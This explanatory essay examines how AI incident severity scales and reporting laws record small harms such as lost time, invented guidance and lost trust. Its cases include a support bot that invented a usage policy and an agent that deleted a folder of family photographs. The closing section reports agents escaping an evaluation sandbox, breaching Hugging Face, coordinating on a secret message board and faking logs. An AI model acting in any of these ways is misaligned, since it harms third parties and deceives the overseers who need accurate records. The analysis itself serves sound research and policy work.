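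Suppose a thousand teams have the same bad Friday and together lose $4 million. That loss would be level 3 in a single event, but as separate incidents it remains a thousand level-1 records. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges this limit on its *Harm Taxonomy* page, saying that because the scale rates individual incidents, "it does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events". Its example is labor displacement, where no single event has to look serious.

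The dollar thresholds can account for diffuse harm. Experts in the survey assessed each risk as a whole over five years, so they could consider the combined damage from many events. Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold because of a similarly combined estimate, from a study of cybercrime's annual worldwide cost. Experts assessing cybercrime this way would not rate it negligible just because most victims lose less than $10,000. The tracker's ratings differ because it applies the thresholds to one incident at a time.

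One way to address this is to group related incidents before rating them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for deciding which incidents need international attention, using MIT's harm categories and severity levels. Raters assess incidents as a cluster if they share a root cause and occur within a set period. In one of the ten cases used to test the procedure, users of the chatbot Grok created sexualized images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. The paper estimates that a single image might rate level 2 or 3, but the whole pattern reaches level 4 or 5.

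However, Gomez and colleagues also report that when they applied the written definitions strictly, neither the Grok case nor a case about psychological harm from chatbots reached level 4 in any category. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining those scores. The procedure still escalated both cases, so the raters seem to have relied on judgment as well as the definitions. Clustering would help the thousand teams less, because their $4 million only reaches level 3 and the severity test requires level 4. That threshold is reasonable for a procedure meant to alert governments, but a company would need a lower one for its own use.

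Clustering also has to come before raters convert losses into levels, because levels can't be added. The losses in a thousand level-1 records could total anything from zero to almost $10 million, which could be level 1, 2 or 3. Mengesha and colleagues avoid this problem when they count harms, because their software estimates a range for each matching AIID entry and then adds the ranges. The tracker could do the same for hours or money when reports contain enough information.

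### False messages and lost trust

Fabricated guidance seems to belong in the new category of epistemic harm, since "epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and belief. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's introduction to the scale names the category but doesn't define it, so the older definitions are the best guide to how it might apply to a small case.

Under the ten original categories, false information fell mainly under toxic or malicious content. Level 2 of that category includes harmful misinformation "affecting thousands". The status message in the overnight task misled five people, so it would be level 1. If epistemic harm also depends on how many people are affected, an agent that invents a policy for one customer will score level 1 too, however badly it misleads that customer. A definition based on how much someone relied on the falsehood, which is closer to the AIID editors' approach,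 could give a higher score.

A single false message can still score higher because of its consequences. If the customer relies on an invented refund policy and loses $15,000, a rater can record level 2 for financial loss. This is arguably the right category for the damage, since a second score for epistemic harm could count it twice. But under the older definitions, a falsehood that wastes time or leaves someone confused without costing them much money scores level 1 in every category, the same as an accurate message that did no harm.

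The definitions mention trust only at level 5, where toxic or malicious content extends to a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust. No lower level mentions a customer who cancels a subscription or a team that checks an agent's work by hand for a month. A rater could record the extra checking as a financial loss, but a month of it would have to cost $10,000 to reach level 2.

### Fifteen years of photographs

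Some losses have no useful price, as a case from February 2026 shows. The venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files on a user's computer, to organize his wife's desktop. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, he also asked it to delete temporary Office files, and it deleted a folder containing about 15 years of family photographs. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the agent deleted over 15,000 photographs, including wedding and childhood pictures.

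Landymore reports from a screenshot in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* that the agent explained its mistake to Davidov. Its script had run a powerful delete command on a folder it took to be separate and empty. The photographs weren't in the computer's trash, and Davidov couldn't find them in iCloud, Apple's online storage. Apple's support staff then told him about a feature that restores files from an earlier point, and he got them back.

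The AIID page for this incident shows no severity scores, but the survey's definitions make the likely scores fairly clear. A stranger would pay almost nothing for someone else's family photographs, so financial loss and property damage are both level 1. Even a few thousand dollars for data recovery wouldn't raise either score. Nobody was physically injured. Privacy is also level 1, because the agent destroyed the pictures without exposing them to anyone. The remaining categories, such as infrastructure and democratic norms, don't apply. The highest score in any of the ten original categories is therefore level 1.

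Those ten scores would have been the same if Apple had been unable to help, which is a more serious weakness than the low score itself. Measured by market value, a scare that ends with a phone call scores the same as the permanent loss of a family's pictures. Replacement cost works for a laptop, because its owner can buy another one, but not for pictures that can't be replaced.

The new category of psychological harm could distinguish the two outcomes. Davidov said he "nearly had a heart attack", but his distress seems to have been short, so a low score would be fair. If the photographs had been permanently lost, a rater could reasonably choose a higher level. This is better than scoring the loss by the photographs' market value, although the score would depend on how much the family told a reporter about their feelings, which is an uncertain basis for comparing incidents.

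The recovery also resembles a near miss, because Davidov's family nearly suffered a much worse loss, which he avoided through a feature he apparently hadn't known about. The tracker's harm score doesn't show this, although it may be the best reason for an engineer to investigate.

Davidov also said publicly that people shouldn't give Cowork access to their real file systems or to anything hard to repair. His loss of trust was probably justified, but the scale has no category for it.

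A reader could still find this kind of failure in the tracker by its cause. The AIID page gives the MIT classification "lack of capability or robustness" and records that the AI caused the harm unintentionally and after release. Developers studying how agents fail at ordinary jobs would do better to search by these labels than by severity.

### How a language model assigns the scores

The version of the tool that Mylius described in April 2025 calls Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarizes the reports, lists the harms by category and classifies the risk. In the second, it rates severity using only the structured information about those harms. Mylius separated the steps because he found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong classifications. The tool also stores a short justification for every decision and a confidence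 rating for each incident, so users can investigate odd scores.

This probably keeps dramatic headlines from skewing the scores, but it also means the second call can't rate anything the first call leaves out. If a news report mentions in passing that a family spent two days recovering files, and the model finds no category for those days in the first call, the severity score can't reflect them.

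Mylius's early spot-checks suggested that for about 20% of incidents, the tool's severity ratings might differ from a human's by one or two points. A few differed by much more, sometimes because the reports lacked detail or were inconsistent. Errors were more common in categories that depend on judgment, such as toxic content, than in numerical ones. He called the tool a proof of concept and asked readers to treat any trends as illustrative.

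The company Arcola AI now runs the pipeline. The June 2026 update describes a more careful test, in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm, making 100 severity ratings each. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus rating for each item. The researchers compared the two reviewers' ratings with each other, and compared ratings from eight language models with the consensus.

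They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ), where *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)²

*O*ᵢⱼ is how often one reviewer chose level *i* and the other level *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is how often this would happen by chance. A two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The two reviewers' score for harm severity was 0.31, which by the usual convention is only "fair".

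They may have agreed most of the time despite that figure. Suppose two reviewers each rate the same 100 harms, all at level 1 or 2. Each chooses level 2 ten times, but they both choose it for the same harm only four times. They agree on 88 of the 100 ratings. By chance they would disagree on 18, and they disagree on 12, so κ = 1 − 12/18, or about 0.33. In this example they nearly always agree that a harm is negligible, but they often disagree about which harms are worse than that. Small losses fall at this boundary, so the tracker's scores may be least reliable for the incidents that matter most here.

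Several models matched or exceeded the 0.31 without changes to their instructions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reasonably concludes that models can approach the reliability of human reviewers on this task. But the human baseline is low and the sample is very small. The comparison also somewhat favors the models, because a consensus reached after discussion should be easier to match than one reviewer's first attempt. Haiku 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, was among the best at matching the consensus on severity, but its classifications overall were the least consistent when the researchers ran the same incident three times.

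The initiative plans a larger study and will then reclassify the whole database with an updated model. Its main page still describes systematic validation as unfinished. For now, a user can have some confidence in a difference between levels 1 and 4, but little in one between levels 1 and 2.

### What sits at level 1

Giudici and colleagues analyzed a copy of the tracker's data from June 10, 2026, which covers 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (about 78%) were at level 1, and 10 were at level 5. The other 322 were rated 0, 2, 3 or 4.

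The 1,166 includes incidents with no reported financial harm as well as small losses, because level 1 covers both. A fake video that cost nobody any money can therefore get the same rating as an agent's $4,000 mistake. The ratings of 0 don't cleanly separate the two groups either. Giudici and colleagues treat a 0 as the absence of any recorded severity, but the tracker's own definition also puts absent harm at level 1. A separate code for "none reported" would be easy to add and would fix part of this problem. A code for "loss reported, amount unknown" would help even more.

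The ten incidents at level 5 need checking too. Even by the lower threshold from the survey's pilot, each would have cost at least $10 billion directly. Market crashes involving trading algorithms might account for some, but the model could have misrated a few.

Financial harm looks more severe when the model can infer it. Giudici and colleagues give a category a higher score when more of its incidents receive high ratings. Financial loss ranks fourth of the ten categories for direct harm, with a score of 0.306, and first for inferred harm, with 0.368. Reports apparently often describe events that would have cost people money without stating a loss directly. The inferred ratings may therefore be more useful for finding lost time and missed deadlines, although they depend more on the model's guesses.

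Adding up the direct losses from incidents rated level 1 would make little difference. If the survey's thresholds apply and the ratings are correct, each of the 1,166 incidents cost less than $10,000, so together they cost less than $11.7 million. One level-3 incident can cost more than eight times that total. The large diffuse losses must mostly come from events that nobody reported to the AIID. Given how much of the database is fraud and AI-generated media, a thousand teams that each lost a day of work would probably contribute few entries or none. A better scale would therefore miss most of these losses too.

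## The AIAAIC harm taxonomy, and a support agent that invented a policy

AIAAIC is a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Its harm taxonomy includes both lost trust and lost opportunity, which the tracker's scale does not. The repository is also larger than the AIID, with 2,249 records to the AIID's 1,505 when Wang and colleagues counted them in June 2026. Of 20 AIAAIC and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both.

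### How volunteers built the taxonomy

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes the work of more than 25 volunteers who answered an open call. From June 2023, the group met at least every two weeks and settled questions by rough consensus. The volunteers surveyed about 50 users of the AIAAIC repository, compared existing taxonomies and asked outside experts to comment on a draft.

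Between February and April 2024 they tested the draft on 39 real incidents, making over 1,000 annotations in nine rounds and rewriting definitions where people had chosen different labels. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as the tracker's kappa does. The same people labelled the incidents and revised the definitions. Nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy when the paper appeared, and a newcomer might well agree with them less.

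The taxonomy has nine types of harm: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. These divide into 69 specific harms, and annotators can give an incident as many labels as necessary. The group called this a first version and expected most later additions to be specific harms.

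Four of the 69 come closest to the losses in the overnight task:

| Loss | Nearest specific harm | How AIAAIC defines it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost time | Business operations/infrastructure damage | "Damage, disruption, or destruction of a business system" or its components | Hours that people lose while every system works |
| Missed deadline | Opportunity loss | "Loss of ability to take advantage of a financial or other opportunity" | The delay itself, if it forfeits nothing |
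| Fabricated guidance | Information degradation | False or "hallucinatory" information that degrades the information ecosystem and misleads people | How many people acted on it |
| Eroded trust | Loss of confidence/trust | "Misleading or unfair" changes in how others view a person, group or organization | Distrust that the agent has earned |

Opportunity loss improves on the CSET categories because an annotator could record that the team in the overnight task missed a review round without guessing what the license would have earned. The taxonomy has no similar category for the 40 hours, which would probably be recorded under financial loss, much as with the OECD's harm types.

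The volunteers designed the taxonomy around more than 1,500 documented cases and saw this as a strength because it tied the categories to real events. It may also explain the gap, since reporters seldom write about a wasted afternoon and the cases would rarely have suggested a category for one.

### Whose trust

The AIAAIC taxonomy classifies "Loss of confidence/trust" as a reputational harm. The definition describes harm to the party that people have stopped trusting, and mentions losing the ability to conduct relationships, raise capital or recruit. These are mainly a company's problems. A customer who no longer believes the company's support emails has a different problem, because they now have to check every answer.

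The words "misleading or unfair" narrow the category further. It covers a false rumor that drives customers away from a sound product, but on a strict reading it doesn't cover customers leaving because the product really is unreliable, since they have judged it correctly. This is sensible, because otherwise every accurate bad review would count as damage, but it excludes the most common way for an agent to lose people's trust, doing bad work in front of them. The definition also covers only views about individuals, groups and organizations, so it leaves out the overnight task, where the team lost trust in a piece of software.

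Trust appears in three other definitions. "Institutional trust loss" concerns public institutions, "electoral interference" includes undermining trust in elections, and "information degradation" includes people losing trust in accurate information. None of them covers a user's confidence in an agent. An annotator can use "over-reliance", one of the psychological harms, to record that someone trusted a system too much, but has no obvious label for the harm to that person when they stop trusting it.

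### A name without a level

AIAAIC's annotators mark each harm as actual or potential. A harm is actual if public sources explicitly state that it happened, and potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. These labels describe the evidence for a harm rather than its severity, so a death and a few hours of lost time are both "actual" if sources report them, and a grave harm that no source has confirmed is "potential".

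The second mark also fits poorly with AIAAIC's own use of the word "harm". Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, define harm as damage or loss that has already occurred and criticize taxonomies that mix it with risk. Pownall founded the repository and co-authored the taxonomy. They object, for example, that a Microsoft taxonomy lists inadequate fail-safes as a harm, when a missing fail-safe causes no harm until something goes wrong.

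The same objection applies to Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a guide for product designers, which lists inaccurate, incomplete and non-transparent output among its categories of harm. A fabricated answer is also a cause of harm rather than a harm in itself. The list still suits designers, who can see a false answer on the screen but not the morning a customer wasted because of it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues separate failures from harms in a study of 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI. They classify the failures, then map each kind to the harms associated with it.

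The taxonomy has no severity levels, and the number of labels on an incident would be a poor substitute because it would mostly reflect how finely the volunteers divided each subject. Environmental harm has eight specific categories and reputational harm has two, so a data center's heavy water use could receive more labels than the ruin of someone's reputation.

*AI Harmonics* tries to add what is missing by placing the harms in annotated AIAAIC incidents on an ordered severity scale. Two of its authors, Sofia Vei and Paolo Giudici, also worked on the AIAAIC taxonomy. The paper calculates how concentrated each type of harm is, using a measure related to the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. Political and physical harms score highest. This could help a government decide which types of harm to work on first, but it gives no rule for deciding whether one missed deadline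 is worse than another.

Abercrombie and colleagues worry that putting an event in a category can make it seem ordinary. For example, a family that has lost something irreplaceable may not feel that "property damage" describes its loss.

### "Sam" and the one-device rule

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, found that it logged them out when they switched computers. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, had changed its login sessions to make them more secure. Cofounder Michael Truell later blamed a session-management bug, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register.

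A user who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam" that presented the logouts as intentional and, as quoted by eWeek, described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Anysphere had no such rule. Sam was an AI system, and *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) quotes an AI adviser who blamed the company for not telling users this.

The story spread through Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and people believed it. The rule was a serious problem for developers, who often work on several machines. CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* quotes one developer who ran ten machines at once, didn't want ten subscriptions and was canceling that day. Another said they were leaving and advised everyone else to do the same.

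Anysphere then said on Reddit that customers could use several machines and that the email was an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". Truell apologized, and the company refunded the user and began labelling AI replies.

Sam is a borderline case of an agent. It answered customers on the company's behalf, but nobody has reported that it changed an account or carried out a longer task, and Goldman distinguishes the episode from failures by autonomous agents. A more capable agent could make the same mistake, and might also enforce the rule by closing the customer's other sessions.

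The number of people who received the false explanation is unclear. eWeek describes one user's email, while a New York Times article excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* mentions several customers. The database entry dates the incident to April 19, the day Fortune published Goldman's article, but complaints had started earlier that week, so researchers can't use that date to work out how long customers had believed the rule.

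### Scoring the Cursor case

"Information degradation" is the obvious first label. The harm was actual, because people believed the email and some said they would act on it. The Reddit thread also spread the invented rule to people who had never written to Sam. That makes the label easier to defend against a strict annotator, who might object that one support email hardly degrades an information ecosystem.

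"Autonomy/agency loss" also fits surprisingly well. Its definition includes losing the ability to make informed decisions, and a customer who cancels because of a rule that doesn't exist has made an uninformed decision.

The cancellations could count as "financial/earnings loss" for Anysphere. But AIAAIC defines harm as damage to third parties, and Anysphere ran the bot, so an annotator could argue that its lost revenue shouldn't count. The evidence is also thin. Goldman refers to reports of users canceling, and CX Today quotes people saying they will, but nobody has published a figure for how many users canceled.

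Whether "Loss of confidence/trust" applies depends on when each customer left. Before the correction, customers thought Anysphere had quietly imposed a harsh restriction, and the label applies because that view was misleading. After the correction, a customer might leave because the company had let an unlabelled bot answer support questions and the bot had made up a rule. Anysphere would lose the same subscription, but the definition doesn't count this as a harm because the customer's view was accurate.

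The logouts disrupted people's work, but the login bug caused them and would have done so without Sam. The AIID lists both the login system and the support bot as implicated AI systems, which could lead a reader to blame AI for the whole disruption. Under the CSET test of a direct link, only the extra damage from the false explanation counts. A customer who believed the email had no reason to keep reporting a fault, and might have spent an afternoon moving to another program or bought a second subscription.

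AIAAIC has no field for those hours, or for how many people believed Sam, how many canceled or how many came back. The AIID entry lists software developers, small businesses and Cursor users as the harmed parties and files the case under "false or misleading information", but it too shows no severity level. The tracker's newer category of epistemic harm might apply, but as the previous section explained, a false rule that reached a few customers would probably score level 1.

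Anysphere's finances would have been a poor guide as well. Goldman gives its annual revenue as $100 million. If a thousand customers had each canceled a $20 monthly subscription, the company would have lost $240,000 a year, or 0.24% of its revenue. In April it was reportedly in talks at a valuation of nearly $10 billion. Eight months later Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*, described Cursor as a $29 billion startup whose AI help desk handled 80% of its own employees' support tickets. The company grew despite any trust it lost, but new customers could have replaced the old ones, so its growth doesn't show that the people who left forgave it.

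Goldman also interviewed a customer who had stopped using Cursor for another reason. Its agent kept failing with the same error, support sent the same canned reply several times, and she decided that chasing a fix was too disruptive. Like the invented rule, which made the news, her experience involved lost time and trust, but it would probably have gone unrecorded if a reporter hadn't asked.

### A refund in Canberra

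The consulting firm Deloitte had a more visible failure the same year. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte's Australian branch about A$440,000 to review the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025, which disclosed the use of a generative AI model and removed the false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund the last installment of its fee.

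AIAAIC's labels for this case would overlap with those for Cursor, since "information degradation" applies to both. "Financial/earnings loss" is easier to justify here because Deloitte's client paid for work that was partly worthless, and an annotator might add "institutional trust loss" because a government department had published the report. The large difference is in how easily outsiders could get the evidence. Rudge could look up the references because the report was public, and anyone could learn the price because the client was a public body. Sam's email went to a private inbox, and people outside Anysphere found out only because the recipient posted it.

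The refund is still a weak measure of the harm. The firm and the department agreed on the amount, and it leaves out the hours that Rudge and the department's staff spent on the errors. The department maintained that the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed. If so, most of the fee bought something useful, and much of the damage was to people's confidence in the rest of the document. On the tracker's scale, even the full fee, around US$290,000, would be level 2.

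### Invented citations in court

Courts produce the best public record of fabricated guidance, because judges and opposing lawyers have reason to look up the cases a filing cites. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has collected the courts' decisions since April 2025. Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

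The number is a count of decisions, not filings. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case when a court has found or implied that a party relied on AI-generated falsehoods, with some exceptions where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The database leaves out fake citations that nobody catches or that a judge ignores. A filing with six invented precedents may count only once.

Robert reports that the quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. He also thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered, and his view is useful because he is the person best placed to exaggerate them.

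The latest drop is probably due in part to incomplete data. The fourth quarter was less than eight weeks old, and at the same pace it would end with about 200 cases. Cases also seem to enter the database late. It held 1,455 on May 17 and gained 879 over the next six months or so. If second-quarter cases were spread evenly, the quarterly figures place only about 700 cases in that period, which suggests that many of the additions were older decisions. The counts for the newest quarters will probably rise. The fall from the first quarter to the third looks more reliable, though later additions could shrink it too.

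A decline in fake citations also doesn't mean that other parts of legal work with AI have become equally safe. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) describes mistakes ranging from invented cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. Anyone with a legal database can expose an invented case, but it takes someone who knows the law to spot a bad argument. Hicks notes that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves.

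The penalties in Charlotin's database mostly reflect what judges thought of the conduct, though the database looks closer to a severity record than AIAAIC's labels do because it also lists the type of fabrication and the outcome. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the fakes when challenged. In Western Australia the same year, a man without a lawyer cited fictitious authorities in an appeal, which the court dismissed without imposing a penalty. In both cases somebody had to search for the missing decisions, and neither record shows how long that took.

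### Trust after an error

Cancellations show that some people leave after a mistake, but not how much trust the rest lose or whether they regain it. Experiments can measure this more directly. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala and colleagues had people play a game in which they saw an AI system's answer and its stated confidence, then bet on whether the answer was right. After only a few confident wrong answers, players trusted the system less and did worse in the game, and their trust recovered very slowly.

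This supports the suspicion that a confident false report damages trust more than an open failure does. It also shows that distrust can last longer than is useful, since players who kept betting cautiously after the system had improved gave up winnings. Trust might recover at quite a different speed in an office, where the stakes are higher than in a game and there are more ways to check an answer.

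Surveys cover real work but can't isolate the effect of an error. In Stack Overflow's annual survey of software developers, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, and the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%. Meanwhile, the share using or planning to use the tools rose from 76% to 84%. Developers may have learned from bad experiences, or the newer users may have been more skeptical to begin with. Either way, a company that tracked only usage would have missed the fall in trust.

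People also keep relying on AI when they shouldn't. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of automation bias in a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group got sound advice on every case, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three. Average accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. If the errors didn't affect the other three cases, they lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points on the cases where they appeared. The trial was small, but all the physicians had been trained to use AI and were free to reject its advice.

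Ordinary office workers probably check less. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. The figures are self-reported, and people who never check may not know about all of their mistakes.

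Microsoft's design guide treats overreliance more strictly than any of the incident scales do. Reviewers score a product on how well it prevents overreliance, and a score of 0 or 1 fails the product whatever its total. The rule applies before release, so it doesn't need an estimate of harm. It also shows that a company can set a firm threshold for misplaced trust if it rates the design and not the user's state of mind.

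People can come to rely too much on an agent because it has worked well. Wang and colleagues found incidents in which people had stopped supervising a system while it was still performing as expected. There was no incident to rate at that point, and the lapse mattered only when the system later failed. In the overnight task, the team may have accepted the status message on Friday morning because earlier ones had been true.

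## What the law makes reportable

Reporting laws use a severity rubric with only two levels. If an event crosses the threshold, a company must report it to the authorities within a fixed time; otherwise, it usually doesn't have to. A legal duty to report could fill some gaps in the public repositories, which mostly contain failures that somebody has publicized. But legislators have so far written these laws with deaths, crippled infrastructure and billion-dollar losses in mind.

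### Three definitions

The OECD's definition of an AI incident isn't binding, but others build on it. It covers "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition in full and note that the OECD's 2025 framework for reporting incidents also uses it. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" with a similar list of harms but higher thresholds. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", a much narrower category.

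| | OECD, AI incident | EU, serious incident | California, critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Any injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health | Death or injury after a developer loses control of a model or someone tampers with or steals its weights; otherwise, harm from a catastrophic risk |
| Harm to property | Any | Serious | Harm from a catastrophic risk |
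| Infrastructure | Disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption | No separate category |
| Rights | Violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights | Breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights | No category |
| No harm yet | Excluded | Excluded | Only some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
| Deadline | None | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

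California's entries in the table depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk" in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The term means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

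SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act adopts SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, replacing an earlier version that required 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The New York law and a similar one in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027 and shorten the reporting period to 72 hours (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. It was due to apply from August 2026, but Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, reports that an amendment in July moved the high-risk duties for a long list of uses to December 2, 2027. Article 55 already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

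Article 73 sets different reporting deadlines for different kinds of incidents, but the deadlines don't rank harms by seriousness. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law, but ten days to report a death, presumably because a failing power grid needs a faster response. It has 15 days to report other serious incidents.

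The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting template in September 2025, and took comments until November 7 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It has also issued a template for general-purpose models. actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make some companies less reluctant to file.

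### Where the four losses fit

The overnight task would probably fall outside the EU's high-risk rules, regardless of the harm it caused. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses, and assembling exhibits for a license application does not resemble any of them. In California, the duty to report falls on whoever trained the underlying model, if the training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That company might never learn about the trouble the task caused five people that Friday.

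If scope weren't a problem, the OECD's "harm to property" would offer the best chance of recording lost time. The OECD's monitor seems to use a broad definition of property, since it labelled the law professor's deleted lecture notes "Economic/Property". Its list of harm types also includes reputational harm. A rater could record the loss of the team's 40 hours as economic or property harm and the damage to the vendor's standing as reputational harm, though neither label would show how many hours were lost.

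If an agent drew up work schedules without legally required rest breaks, employees would lose free time and their employer would break labor law. The OECD definition covers such a breach even if it causes no serious harm. The EU definition might also cover it if rest breaks counted as a fundamental right.

The words "series of events" matter for diffuse harm because a rater could use them to treat the same failure at 300 companies as one incident. SB 53 rules this out by requiring the damage to arise from a single incident. At $4,000 each, more than 250,000 failures like the overnight task would have to occur before the total exceeded $1 billion, and they would still be separate incidents. Staff time also probably doesn't count as damage to property or loss of it.

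A missed deadline is most likely to be reportable when it deprives someone of a right. If a public agency's AI system missed the dates for renewing welfare benefits and families lost their payments, that could breach EU duties on fundamental rights, and some systems that control access to public services are high-risk. But as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance For Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains, the draft guidance limits reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter on a large scale. A missed renewal that affected one family therefore wouldn't qualify, though the same fault might if it affected thousands. This test includes how widely a harm spreads, which most of the scales in earlier sections leave out. The missed deadline in the overnight task wouldn't be reportable on this ground, because the team lost a business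 opportunity rather than a right.

Fabricated guidance counts under the OECD and EU definitions only if it leads to a listed harm. Serious incidents could include an invented drug dose that seriously injures a patient, but not an invented rule about software subscriptions. SB 53 can make deception reportable even when it harms nobody, but a false status message to a customer doesn't qualify. The model must deceive its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

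None of the three definitions lists loss of trust. The Commission says one aim of Article 73 is to build public trust in AI, but a company doesn't have to report that it has lost its customers' trust. This is reasonable, since such a duty would be very hard to enforce.

Even when an incident is reportable, the report might not record the hours or money lost. California requires a reporting form to include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could mention these losses in the description but doesn't have to.

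### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

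Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, then announced it on July 16. OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. In late August the research nonprofit METR and another group published an investigation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents had found a message board that agents used secretly, and 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

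The known burden on Hugging Face was mostly the work of investigating. *The five-day gap*, an article for law firms, reports that the company logged over 17,000 events and used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline and work out the extent of the damage, but still couldn't tell which model was responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call this a real burden on an uninvolved third party but describe the monetary harm as limited. Neither source estimates how many hours the investigation took.

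At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. Three of the law's four categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage, so they clearly didn't apply. The fourth covers deception of the developer, and Arnold and Llerena find each part of it uncertain. In July they couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the exception for evaluations probably didn't apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. KQED reads the exception more broadly and says it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

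The faked logs, which METR reported about two weeks after Snow spoke, strengthen the case for deception. But Arnold and Llerena considered materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest requirement to meet, and the logs don't settle whether it was met. Someone could reasonably argue that hundreds of agents cooperating in an unauthorized attack demonstrate such a risk. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found that no AI breakout had clearly met the state definition.

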